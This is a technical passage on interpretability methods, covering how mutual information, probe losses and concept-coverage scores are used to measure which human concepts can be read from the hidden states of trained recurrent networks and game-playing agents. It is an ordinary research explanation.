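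The researchers also compared the results with sparse probes, which are limited to a few units. The probes missed the most selective pairs, and the researchers concluded that finding such pairs requires an exhaustive search. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because a sparse probe selects units that predict a concept well, regardless of whether those units also respond to something else.

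Selectivity depends heavily on the concept list. Suppose a unit has a saliency of 0.28 for "I have the flag" and 0.07 for each of four other concepts. Its selectivity for the flag is 0.28/0.56, or 0.5. If somebody adds "I am not carrying the flag" to the list, that concept also scores 0.28 and the selectivity drops to 0.33, although the unit hasn't changed. Longer lists also lower selectivity. In TabPFN, selectivity was higher for the 24 broadest codes than for the several hundred narrower ones, and the researchers attribute this to how the formula divides the total.

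Uncorrected bias makes this worse. A unit that carries 0.28 bits about one concept and nothing about 199 others should have a selectivity of 1. If chance adds 0.02 bits to the estimate for each of the others, the errors add up to about 4 bits and the selectivity falls to 0.07.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) used an earlier, less direct version of these measures. (A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one thing, such as the sight of your grandmother.) It ranked the units by their mutual information with each concept and defined saliency as minus the logarithm of the fraction of units that scored at least as high. But some unit always ranks first, even if no unit carries much information about the concept. In an older TabPFN with 2,304 units, one unit reached the maximum saliency for transport accidents, but its selectivity was only 0.30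 and the result was not significant.

The best pairs were significant in two of the four prediction tasks. The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a unit associated with congenital malformations, and Knauer and Rodner report no grandmother cells. They acknowledge that their test treats scores as independent across units and concepts, which ignores the network's layers and the hierarchy of the codes. The later tool's permutation test avoids that assumption.

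### What single-unit scores miss

The first section described a concept that no linear probe can read. It is the exclusive or (XOR) of two independent coin-flip units, which is true whenever the units differ. If we know only the first unit, the second is still a fair coin, so the concept still has a 50% chance of being true. Each unit alone therefore has 0 bits of mutual information with the concept. The two units together determine the concept, so their joint mutual information with it is 1 bit. A sweep over single units would miss this concept.

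Scoring pairs of units would find a concept that two units encode only jointly, but 512 units form 130,816 pairs, so testing 200 concepts would require about 26 million tests. It would also leave combinations of three or more units unexamined. On a much smaller scale, *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* (2021) trained recurrent networks on a generalised XOR task and analysed every pair of hidden units. It separated the information about the network's output that one unit carries alone from the information that only the pair provides. This analysis identified individual units with a distinct role that did not show up when the researchers inspected the geometry of the hidden states.

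Single-unit mutual information finds the middle-lane unit that a linear probe misses, but it can miss a concept spread thinly across many units. Suppose each of 400 units shifts by +0.1 when the concept is true and by −0.1 when it is false, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Each unit then carries about 0.007 bits, which is less than the bias in the 1,000-sample example, yet a linear probe that adds up all 400 units is right 98% of the time.

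*Multiway Multislice PHATE* trained a 20-unit LSTM to tell which of eight directions a monkey was reaching in from recordings of its brain activity. At many points in training, it estimated the mutual information between the direction and each unit at each of the sequence's 600 steps, and averaged the estimates over the units. The average rose during training and was consistently higher after about step 350 than before it.

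The researchers describe this as the total information about the direction in the hidden state, but an average over units doesn't measure that. Twenty copies of one unit would have the same average as twenty units that each carry a different part of the answer, and two units that encode the answer only through their XOR would add nothing to the average. The researchers also estimated the information on the network's training examples, from a dataset of only 193 recordings, so the estimates may include some chance association and memorised detail. The late advantage is more convincing because linear probes, tested on held-out recordings, show it too.

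### From a probe's loss to bits

Measuring the information in the whole hidden state requires the joint distribution of all its units. We can't estimate this distribution by binning, since even two bins per unit would divide a 512-unit state into $2^{512}$ cells. A probe avoids this problem.

Let $q(c\mid h)$ be the probability that a probe assigns to class $c$ after reading the hidden state $h$, and $p(c\mid h)$ the true probability. The probe's expected cross-entropy, which is its average loss on new data in bits, splits into two parts:

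$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 q(C\mid h)\bigr] = H(C\mid h) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[D\bigl(p(\cdot\mid h)\,\Vert\, q(\cdot\mid h)\bigr)\bigr]$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains for anyone who knows $h$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The loss is therefore at least $H(C\mid h)$, and subtracting it from the concept's entropy gives

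$$I(h;C) \;\ge\; H(C) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 q(C\mid h)\bigr]$$

Suppose a concept is true half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit, and a probe's held-out loss is 0.35. Software usually reports this loss in nats, so we divide by 0.693 to get 0.50 bits. Subtracting this from 1 bit shows that the hidden state contains at least 0.50 bits of information about the concept.

The bound depends on the probe's probabilities as well as its accuracy. For the unit in the 100-step table, a probe that answers with 80% confidence has a loss of 0.72 bits, so the bound is 0.28 bits, which equals the mutual information. A probe that gives the same answers with 99% confidence is also right 80% of the time, but its loss is 1.34 bits, so the bound is −0.34 bits and therefore uninformative. If a probe was trained on a balanced sample, its probabilities also need correcting before its loss is used to calculate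 the bound.

The loss also has to be measured on held-out data, because a probe that memorised its training labels would make the state appear to contain all the information about the concept. The held-out loss is still an estimate from a finite test set, so it needs an error margin based on the number of episodes.

### Can a layer add information?

Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if probing is a way to estimate mutual information, a stronger probe is always better, because a lower loss gives a tighter bound. They rejected the usual worry that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself, writing that in information-theoretic terms there is no difference between learning the task and probing for linguistic structure.

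They then drew a more troubling conclusion from the data-processing inequality, which holds that no calculation on an input can add information about anything outside it. If a network computes $h$ from an input $x$, then

$$I(h;C) \le I(x;C)$$

The two sides are equal if we can work out the input from the hidden state. Pimentel and colleagues argued that this is effectively true of language models that turn each sentence into a set of vectors. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence, whatever the model has learned. On this view, measuring how much information about grammar a layer contains is not a sensible way to find out what training has achieved.

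For a recurrent network, $x$ has to be the whole history of inputs, because $h_t$ can contain more about the past than the current frame does. The inequality also doesn't rank the layers by how much information they contain at a single step. The second layer's state at step $t$ depends on its own previous state as well as the first layer's current one, so it can retain information that the first layer has since overwritten.

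The main reply is that mutual information leaves out the difficulty of using the information. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that somebody is able to use:

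$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to C) = H_{\mathcal V}(C) - H_{\mathcal V}(C\mid h)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(C\mid h)$ is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve with $h$ as input, and $H_{\mathcal V}(C)$ is the lowest achievable without $h$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes, the middle-lane unit and the XOR pair each have 1 bit of mutual information but 0 bits of usable information.

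Usable information can increase from one layer to the next, as when probe error falls across the layers of ResNet-50. This increase doesn't violate the data-processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

For a linear probe, the concept's entropy minus the held-out loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. It also estimates the linearly usable information if the fitted probe is close to the best linear one. The argument of Pimentel and colleagues is therefore a good reason not to treat a weak probe's low score as evidence that the information is absent. Comparing linear probes across layers is still useful, because those comparisons measure how the network has arranged its information.

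Which set of predictors to choose remains open. Linear predictors are a natural choice for $h$, since every unit that takes $h$ as input first computes a weighted sum of it. But later layers and time steps can compute far more than a single weighted sum, so the network may still be able to use information that a linear probe can't.

### Recurrent states and beliefs

Another way to estimate the information in a whole state is to train a second network. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) did this for agents that can't see everything they need. In one task, the agent walks down a corridor 50 steps long and must turn up or down at the end to reach a treasure. Only the first observation shows which way to turn. The researchers computed the belief at each step, which is the probability an ideal observer would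 assign to each possible situation. They then estimated how much information the hidden state carried about that belief.

Their estimator is a network $T$ that reads a hidden state $h$ and a belief $b$ and returns a number. It sees real pairs from the same step, and pairs that the researchers made by shuffling. Training adjusts $T$ to make the right-hand side of this inequality as large as possible:

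$$I(h;b) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\bigl[T(h,b)\bigr] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\bigl[e^{T(h,b)}\bigr]$$

The better $T$ separates real pairs from shuffled ones, the higher the bound. The inequality holds for exact averages. With a finite sample, $T$ can memorise the pairs and the estimate can exceed the true mutual information, so Dong, Oktay and colleagues (2019), in *On Predictive Information in RNNs*, stress the importance of held-out data. Lambrechts and colleagues give a formula that evaluates $T$ on the same 10,000 pairs used to train it.

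The corridor task allows a check on the mutual information estimates because the correct maximum is known, and the estimates did not exceed it, at least in this task. There are 102 possible situations, and an agent following the best strategy is in each equally often, so the belief has an entropy of $\log_2 102$, or 6.67 bits. Estimates for the best agents reached about 6.5 bits. In a corridor of 100 steps, the maximum is 7.66 bits, and the estimates reached about 7.0.

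Mutual information results depend heavily on the choice of estimator. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* recounts a dispute over whether networks discard information about their inputs as they learn. An early study of small networks found a phase in which they do. Others found no such phase when they used a different activation function and different ways of binning, and a later review concluded that the choice of estimator greatly affects the results.

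Lambrechts and colleagues compared five types of recurrent network, including the LSTM and the GRU. Information about the belief increased during training, and agents whose hidden states carried more of it tended to earn more reward. The linear correlation between this information and reward was 0.82 in the 50-step corridor and ranged from 0.53 to 0.60 in the other four tasks, which included a longer corridor and two versions of a foggy mountain walk. Many of the data points come from the same networks at different stages of training, so anything that increases during training would correlate with reward. The correlations are consistent with agents needing the information, but they can't establish that agents use it.

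We also can't tell from the total number of bits which information the state contains. The 102 situations are 51 positions in each of two mazes. If a network's state encoded its exact position but not which way to turn, it would contain $\log_2 51$, or 5.67 bits, and the network would still choose no better than chance at the end of the corridor. The direction of the turn accounts for only 1 bit of the 6.67. No network with less than 5 bits earned the highest reward in this task, but the turn alone can't explain that threshold. Training also favors encoding position, because these networks learn to predict future rewards, which are worth less the further away they are. To find out whether a network retains the direction of the turn, we would have to measure the information about that concept separately.

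The researchers did measure some variables separately. They added one or four randomly drifting variables that were irrelevant to the task, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, information about the relevant variables generally rose while information about the irrelevant ones fell, and both trends continued long after the GRU agent had found the best strategy. With four irrelevant variables in the corridor task, however, the GRU's hidden state still carried more bits about them than about the maze, because they had more entropy, so a ranking by raw bits would have put them first.

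In one type of network, however, the bistable recurrent cell, training on the corridor task did not reduce the information about the extra variables, even when there was only one. With four extra variables, its information about the maze did not increase either, and the agent earned little reward. A hidden state can therefore carry a lot of information about a variable simply because the variable was in the input and training never removed that information.

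## How is concept coverage scored?

Concept coverage has no standard definition, and researchers use the term for very different quantities. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) defines the coverage of a neuron's description, such as "contains a table", as the share of images that the description correctly sorts into those that activate the neuron and those that don't. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) defines coverage as the share of classes in a broad category, such as dogs, that one feature responds to. A feature that responds to a single class gets a perfect 1, because the narrowest category that fits it is the class itself. Several other rules, unlike these two, measure how much of a list of concepts a network captures, but they can give very different figures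 for the same network.

### From a grid of scores to one number

In the grid of scores from a concept sweep, let $S_{js}$ be the score of concept $j$ at site $s$, and let $J$ be the number of concepts. The simplest rules keep only the best score for each concept:

$$B_j = \max_s S_{js}$$

The share of concepts that reach a threshold $\tau$, which the first section introduced, is then the *threshold coverage*:

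$$\text{Cov}_\tau = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[B_j \ge \tau]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The *mean best score* needs no threshold:

$$\bar B = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j B_j$$

A stricter version of threshold coverage also requires each concept to beat its baseline score $b_j$ by some margin $\delta$:

$$\text{Cov}_{\tau,\delta} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[B_j \ge \tau \ \text{and}\ B_j - b_j \ge \delta]$$

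The table below uses made-up AUROCs for six concepts from Capture the Flag. The baseline is the same kind of probe on the raw input.

| Concept | Best site | Raw input | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have the flag | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| My teammate has the flag | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| I saw an opponent recently | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| I am facing a wall | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| I will be in the opponent's base soon | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
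| Both flags are away from their bases | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.80, coverage is 4/6, or 67%. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 adds the concept about the opponent's base and raises coverage to 5/6, or 83%. But probes on the raw input also reach 0.75 for three of the six concepts. If we require a gain of at least 0.10 over the raw input, coverage at 0.75 drops to 3/6, because the flag and the wall no longer count.

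The mean best score is 0.83, which matches the 83% by coincidence but measures something different. A network whose state carried no information about any of the concepts would have a threshold coverage of 0 and a mean AUROC of about 0.5.

The mean also doesn't show how the scores are spread. If all six concepts scored 0.83, the mean would be the same, but coverage would be 100% at a threshold of 0.80 and zero at 0.85. Researchers can avoid relying on one threshold by plotting coverage against every threshold from 0 to 1. The area under this curve equals the mean best score, since a concept with a best score of 0.92 counts as captured for 92% of the thresholds.

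We can't derive the right threshold from the scores. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, write that there is no clear point between an R-squared of 0 and 1 at which a concept is definitely present. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use an AUROC threshold of 0.65 as a compromise between real signal and label errors.

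### Counting the concepts that single units match

Other rules require a single unit to match the concept, whereas a probe can combine all the units at a site. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did this for image classifiers, using a collection of images called Broden with labels for about 1,200 visual concepts. They treated a unit as "on" wherever its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared the region $M_k$ where unit $k$ is on with the region $L_c$ that people had labelled with concept $c$, adding up the areas over many images:

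$$\text{IoU}_{kc} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

This is the *intersection over union*, which is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Each unit receives the label of its best-matching concept, provided the IoU exceeds 0.04. The layer's score is the number of different labels, which Bau and colleagues call unique detectors:

$$D = \Bigl|\bigl\{\arg\max_c \text{IoU}_{kc} \;:\; \max_c \text{IoU}_{kc} > 0.04\bigr\}\Bigr|$$

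Two hundred units that all detect dogs add only one to this count. A unit that is on at 0.5% of locations can score at most 0.1 for a concept that fills 5% of them, even if it is never on anywhere else, so the threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it looks. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

Unit counts can fall sharply while probe scores stay the same. Bau and colleagues took a layer of 256 units from AlexNet, an early image classifier, and randomly rotated its activations, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could undo it, and a linear probe could do the same with different weights. The count therefore measures how closely concepts match single units, while threshold coverage with probes measures how many concepts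 are linearly readable.

The count also depends on whether one unit may match several concepts. Benson and colleagues allow this in their study of models that summarise satellite data as 64 or 128 numbers for each 10-metre pixel. Individual numbers from the raw summary covered 151 of 159 land classes. *Network Dissection* gives each unit only one label, so under its rule they could have covered at most 128.

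The same study tested sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. The trained autoencoders covered between 111 and 146 classes, fewer than the raw numbers did. But the raw numbers are much harder to interpret one by one. A typical raw number matched 12 of 20 broad groups of classes, while on one of the two models, 88% of the trained autoencoders' features matched at most one group. A random dictionary of features also had high coverage without any training, at 120 classes.

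### The best single feature for each concept

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, replaced the count with an average of F1 scores. They trained sparse autoencoders on two language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. Their main chess list has 768 concepts, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. A feature $f_i$ gives the answer "yes" when it exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum value, and coverage is the mean over concepts of the best F1 that any single feature achieves:

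$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \max_{t}\,\max_{i}\; F_1(f_i, t;\, j)$$

They tried ten values of $t$, from 0 to 0.9. For comparison, they also trained autoencoders on a copy of each model with random weights, and linear probes on the trained model.

| Mean F1 for piece positions | Chess | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Best single features, random weights | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Best single features, trained model | 0.48 | 0.52 |
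| Linear probes, trained model | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The probes show that the chess model's activations contain nearly the whole board, so the coverage score of 0.48 reflects the features rather than what the model has learned. Many features detect a combination, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. When such a feature is active, there is nearly always a pawn on e4, but the feature is inactive in most positions with a pawn there, so its F1 for the pawn is low. Karvonen and colleagues combined many such features to reconstruct the board with an F1 of 0.85.

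Common concepts also inflate an average F1. If a concept is true in a share $p$ of cases, a feature that is always active has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. For a concept that is true 35% of the time, this is 0.52. The best feature for "the player can give check" scored 0.54 in the trained chess model and 0.52 in the one with random weights. For "the player is in check", the scores were 1.00 and 0.13, so only the second concept provides evidence that training made a difference.

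### When the network supplies the categories

The rules so far start from a human list and search the network for matches. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, also searched in the other direction. They took the vectors that a language model produces for the words in a text, grouped similar vectors into 600 clusters, and compared the clusters with human categories such as "plural noun". A cluster $e$ matches a category $h$ if at least a share $\theta$ of its words belong to that category, and they set $\theta$ at 0.95. With $E$ for the set of clusters and $H$ for the set of categories, the two measures are

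$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\max_{h}\frac{|e\cap h|}{|e|}\ge\theta\Bigr]$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\max_{e}\frac{|e\cap h|}{|e|}\ge\theta\Bigr]$$

Alignment is the share of clusters that match a human category, and coverage is the share of human categories that match a cluster. In both formulas, the denominator inside the brackets is the size of the cluster. A cluster of 100 plural nouns therefore covers the plural-noun category, even if another 10,000 plural nouns are in clusters mixed with other words.

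Hawasly and colleagues average alignment and coverage into a single score, which can hide a large gap between them. For parts of speech, in the last layer of a model trained to label them, both were about 60%. For a much finer set of grammatical categories, the average was 47%, but alignment was 70.5% and coverage only 23.6%, because most clusters matched one of the same few categories.

### Adding training time

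McGrath and colleagues added training time as a third axis to the grid by repeating their sweep on many saved versions of AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Unlike a recurrent network, it reads the last eight positions at once, then passes them through 20 blocks of layers. The researchers wrote 116 concepts, such as forks and pins, and took others from the evaluation function of the chess program Stockfish. They fitted a sparse linear probe for each concept at every block of each saved version, which takes 2,320 probes per version for the 116 concepts alone.

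The score for numerical concepts was R-squared. For yes-or-no concepts, it was twice the accuracy minus 1, measured on test sets with equal numbers of true and false cases, so guessing gets 0 and a perfect probe gets 1. The two scores are not directly comparable, because a threshold of 0.5 means explaining half the variance in a numerical concept but getting 75% of answers right for a yes-or-no concept.

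The scores for one concept form a grid of blocks by training steps, which McGrath and colleagues call a what-when-where plot. Writing $S_{jlt}$ for the score of concept $j$ at layer $l$ after $t$ training steps, we can turn these plots into a coverage curve over training:

$$\text{Cov}_\tau(t) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \mathbf{1}\bigl[\max_l S_{jlt} \ge \tau\bigr]$$

Many concepts became easier to read from about 32,000 training steps, out of a million. Stockfish's overall assessment of a position reached an R-squared above 0.75 in the tenth block by 64,000 steps. Some concepts, including the balance of threats, peaked in an early block of the trained network and then became much harder to read, so measuring only the last block would underestimate their coverage. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, stayed close to zero everywhere.

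Every version was tested on the same positions from human games, so any change in a score had to come from the network. When the labels depend on the player's own behavior, as in the Sokoban study, a coverage curve reflects changes in both the network and the labels.

### What moves the score when the network stays the same

Adding easy concepts to the list raises coverage. If we add four concepts that are plainly visible on the screen to the Capture the Flag table, each with an AUROC of 0.95, coverage at 0.80 rises from 4/6 to 8/10. Coverage also depends on how each concept is defined. Karvonen and colleagues ignore chess pieces that are still on their starting squares, because the move number alone predicts those well. Under this rule, they could reconstruct almost none of the board from the chess model's first layer, with an F1 of 0.01, but the same layer scored 0.52 without the rule.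 The remedy is to fix and publish the list and its definitions before running any probes, and to report coverage separately for easy and hard concepts, alongside the baseline.

Near-duplicates make coverage count one concept several times. If we add three rewordings of "I have the flag" to the original table, coverage at 0.80 rises from 67% to 78% (7/9). Under the rule that also requires a gain of 0.10, coverage at 0.75 drops from 50% to 33% (3/9), because none of the rewordings beats the raw input. The 200 concepts in the real Capture the Flag study come from only 40 questions, so a question about a long-lasting state may count several times with almost the same labels.

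Removing identical words still leaves near-duplicates. Dalal and colleagues reduced 50 descriptions of one neuron to 15 words, which still included "floor" and "flooring", and "window" and "windowpane". It is safer to compare the labels and merge concepts whose labels match in nearly all steps. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms in Broden, and Benson and colleagues sorted their classes into 20 groups. Each group should then count once, under a stated rule for when it passes, because accepting a group when any one member passes is more lenient than requiring all members to pass.

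The labelled data can change the result as much as the list does. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues labelled 123 neurons of one scene classifier twice, using two image collections. Sixty of the neurons received very different labels. One was labelled a pool table detector using the first collection and a horse detector using the second. They also fitted a linear classifier for each of 32 concepts on each collection. The classifiers had average AUROCs of over 85%, but the two weight vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, which means their directions were nearly unrelated (identical directions would give 1). Threshold coverage could therefore be similar on both collections even though the probes rely on different things.

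Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the two collections differ too much in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. They recommend using data that resemble the network's training data. For a game-playing network, that means states from its own play. Measuring coverage again on a second dataset, such as games against different opponents, would show how much it depends on the first.

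Reporting the best site can also inflate the score through luck alone. A sweep over three layers, two kinds of state and four ranges of time steps has 24 sites. Suppose a concept's true AUROC is 0.77 at all of them, and each measured score has an independent, roughly normal error with a standard error of 0.02. The highest of 24 such scores is on average 1.95 standard errors above the true value:

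$$0.77 + 1.95 \times 0.02 \approx 0.81$$

The best site's score is therefore about 0.04 too high, and the concept passes a threshold of 0.80. A single site chosen in advance would pass by luck about 7% of the time, but at least one of the 24 would pass about 81% of the time. If a score of 0.78 in the table came from picking the best site, the true score would probably be about 0.74, and coverage at a threshold of 0.75 would drop from 5/6 to 4/6. The bias is smaller if the errors at different sites are correlated or one site is clearly better than the rest.

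Choosing the site, unit or cut-off on separate validation episodes removes this bias. With the same standard error, the best of 512 equally good units would score about 0.06 too high. An untrained baseline network should also get the same search over 24 sites. Correcting for multiple tests shows which scores could be due to chance but doesn't remove the inflation.

If the units come from a sparse autoencoder, its settings also affect coverage. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) found that coverage of a set of supervised concepts rose when more features were allowed to be active at once. Karvonen and colleagues found higher coverage with 8,192 features than with 4,096. Two networks are only comparable if their autoencoders have the same number of features and the same average number of active features, with the random-weight version as a baseline.

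### Coverage is not the share of the network explained

A coverage of 80% means that 80% of the concepts on the list can be read from the hidden states, not that we understand 80% of the network. Suppose the list has six yes-or-no concepts, and linear probes can read all of them perfectly from one hidden state of 512 units. Coverage is 100%, but the six probes read at most six directions in that state. The activations could change in at least 506 other directions without changing any probe's answer.

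In a recurrent network, the list can also miss most of what the state has to hold. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a task in which the network must repeat its input after a delay of $\tau$ steps. For $d$ features, the state has to keep $d(\tau+1)$ values, one for each feature at the current step and at each of the previous $\tau$ steps. With ten features and a delay of four steps, that is 50 values. A list of the ten current values could reach full coverage while leaving out the other 40.

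It is just as hard to tell from a low coverage score how much of the network the concepts explain. The list may include concepts that the network doesn't use, or that it stores in a form the test can't detect. In the chess model, linear probes for forks and pins reached an F1 of only about 0.67. Karvonen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't represent them linearly, and say further experiments are needed to tell whether it represents them at all.

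Alignment comes closer to measuring the share of the network that the concepts cover, because it divides by the number of clusters found in the network. But the researcher chooses that number, and a large cluster counts the same as a small one. McGrath and colleagues instead used the network's output as the reference. They fitted a linear model that predicts AlphaZero's estimate of who will win from the values of human concepts. The R-squared of such a model is the share of the variation in the output that the concepts can account for, although the network may compute the output in some other way.

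A concept that counts as captured may still differ from what the network represents. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's overall assessment made its largest errors. In all 12 of those where the probe's estimate favoured White more than Stockfish's did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further ahead during an exchange of pieces, so its evaluation function doesn't have to allow for a piece that is about to be taken. AlphaZero searches differently, and its network has to make some allowance for this. With a threshold of 0.75, the concept would count as captured even though the probe's largest errors follow a consistent pattern.

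## Which concepts have been found in trained recurrent networks?

Researchers have decoded information about many human concepts from recurrent networks that were not trained to represent them. In networks that play team games, linear probes can identify who holds the flag and which player is nearest the ball. In a network that forecasts river flow, they recover soil moisture, and in one that navigates without sight, they detect whether the last step caused a collision. Four studies from 2018 to 2023 provide most of this evidence. They used different baselines, so high scores can mean different things in different studies.

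### Flags, bases and teammates

The largest concept list comes from Jaderberg and colleagues, whose network learned Capture the Flag from screen pixels and the points it scored. The network received 15 images per second and trained for about 450,000 five-minute games on randomly generated maps. The sweep covered 4.5 million situations, as many as one player encounters in 1,000 games.

The researchers got 200 concepts from 40 questions by asking each question at five time offsets, from 20 frames before the hidden state to 20 frames after it. At 15 frames per second, 20 frames last 1.3 seconds, though they last only a third of a second if the researchers were counting the game's own 60 frames per second. If a teammate carries the flag for ten seconds, the label for the present and the label for 1.3 seconds earlier agree for 8.7 of those seconds. So we can't use these offsets to learn whether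 the network remembers who held the flag a minute ago, unless the question itself asks about earlier events.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression for each concept and gave the true and false cases equal weight. They divided the games into three groups and tested the probe on each group after fitting it on the other two (three-fold cross-validation by episode). Splitting by episode avoids the leakage between neighbouring steps that a random split allows.

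The AUROC for detecting that both flags lie away from their bases was 91% for the main network and 70% for a self-play baseline (see the first section). The baseline learned by playing against copies of itself, with the game's standard points as its reward. Contrary to what was suggested earlier, it is not the network trained only on wins and losses. The baseline learned to play, but its skill levelled off below that of strong human players. It also had a single ordinary LSTM, while the main network had two LSTMs running at different speeds and a separate memory module. The 21-point gap could come from the training method, the greater skill or the different design, and this comparison can't separate them. Jaderberg and colleagues also included an untrained network in the sweep, but they report its scores only in a chart.

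Repeating the sweep on saved versions of the network showed the order in which concepts became readable. Concepts about the player's own base came first, followed by those about the opponent's base and picking up the flag. Concepts about the teammate's situation and about tagging opponents, which puts them briefly out of play, came later. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the early flag knowledge as immediately useful. This plausibly explains the order, but they did not test it, for example by changing which events earn points.

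Some of this knowledge also became concentrated in single neurons during training. After 45,000 games, information such as whether the teammate held the flag was spread over many neurons. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron was active if and only if the teammate had the flag. To find such neurons, the researchers recorded 100 games against scripted opponents and, for each concept, used a one-question decision tree to pick the neuron and cut-off that best separated true cases from false ones. Four neurons in the main network counted as distinctly selective, compared with two in the self-play baseline. A linear probe can read a concept whether it is spread out or held in one neuron, so a study using only probes could have missed the change. However, the 30 networks in the training population sometimes copied one another's weights, so the version measured at 200,000 games may not be a direct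 descendant of the one measured at 45,000.

The researchers did not alter any of these neurons to see whether the network would play differently, but they measured which parts of the image affect a neuron that tracks whether an opponent is holding a flag. Its activation depended at first on the flag carrier and two steps later on both opponents. After the carrier had been tagged and the flag returned, it depended on the information displayed on the screen.

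The probes read only the states of the two LSTMs, so the sweep could also have missed anything stored in the separate memory module. That module appears to hold information about places. In indoor games, once the player had found the entrances to both bases, the network mostly retrieved memories formed at those entrances.

### Is the hidden state easier to read than the input?

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, compared the hidden state with the network's input, which the Capture the Flag sweep does not do. They trained humanoid figures with 56 controllable joints to play two-against-two football in a physics simulator. Every 30 milliseconds, each player's LSTM network receives measurements instead of an image: the player's joint angles and movements, and the positions and velocities of the ball, the goals and the other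 players relative to the player's body.

For each concept, Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe on the raw observations, a linear probe on the LSTM state, and a non-linear probe (a small neural network) on the LSTM state. They joined observations from five consecutive steps so that the probe on observations could estimate speeds and had some short-term memory. If the linear probe does better on the LSTM state than on the observations, the concept is easier to read from the state than from the recent input. If the non-linear probe does better than the linear one on the LSTM state, the state contains information that the linear probe can't use.

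Their score is balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on the true cases and its accuracy on the false ones, so guessing gets 0.5. These are some of the results:

| Concept | Linear, raw observations | Linear, LSTM state | Non-linear, LSTM state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is on the ground | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ball is within 2 m of the opponents' goal | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Player is closest to the ball | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
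| Teammate is closest to the ball | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Player is shooting | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Player is dribbling | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Teammate is on the ground | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Opponent is on the ground | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Liu and colleagues describe 44 concepts, all about the present, and their results table lists 39. For 36 of those 39, the linear probe scored higher on the LSTM state than on the raw observations, and for 26 the gain was at least 0.10. The largest gain was for whether the player is closest to the ball. Working this out from positions requires comparing distances, which involve squares of the coordinates. A weighted sum of the observations therefore does poorly, but the network has apparently already done much of this calculation in producing its state.

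Training may not account for all of these gains. Even an untrained LSTM computes many non-linear combinations of its inputs, and some of these would probably help a linear probe estimate distances. It also retains some information from before the five steps given to the raw-input probe. Liu and colleagues did not include an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the 0.23 gain for the closest player came from learning to play.

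Three concepts became harder to read: whether the teammate is intercepting the ball, whether a teammate is on the ground, and whether an opponent is on the ground. The first drop, from 0.75 to 0.69, is smaller than the margin of error, but the other two are much clearer. The non-linear probe recovers very little of those two losses, which suggests that the network discarded much of this information rather than just rearranging it. Liu and colleagues suggest that whether a teammate has fallen may matter less for the player's behaviour. The player's own falls, which it has to respond to by getting up, remain almost perfectly readable.

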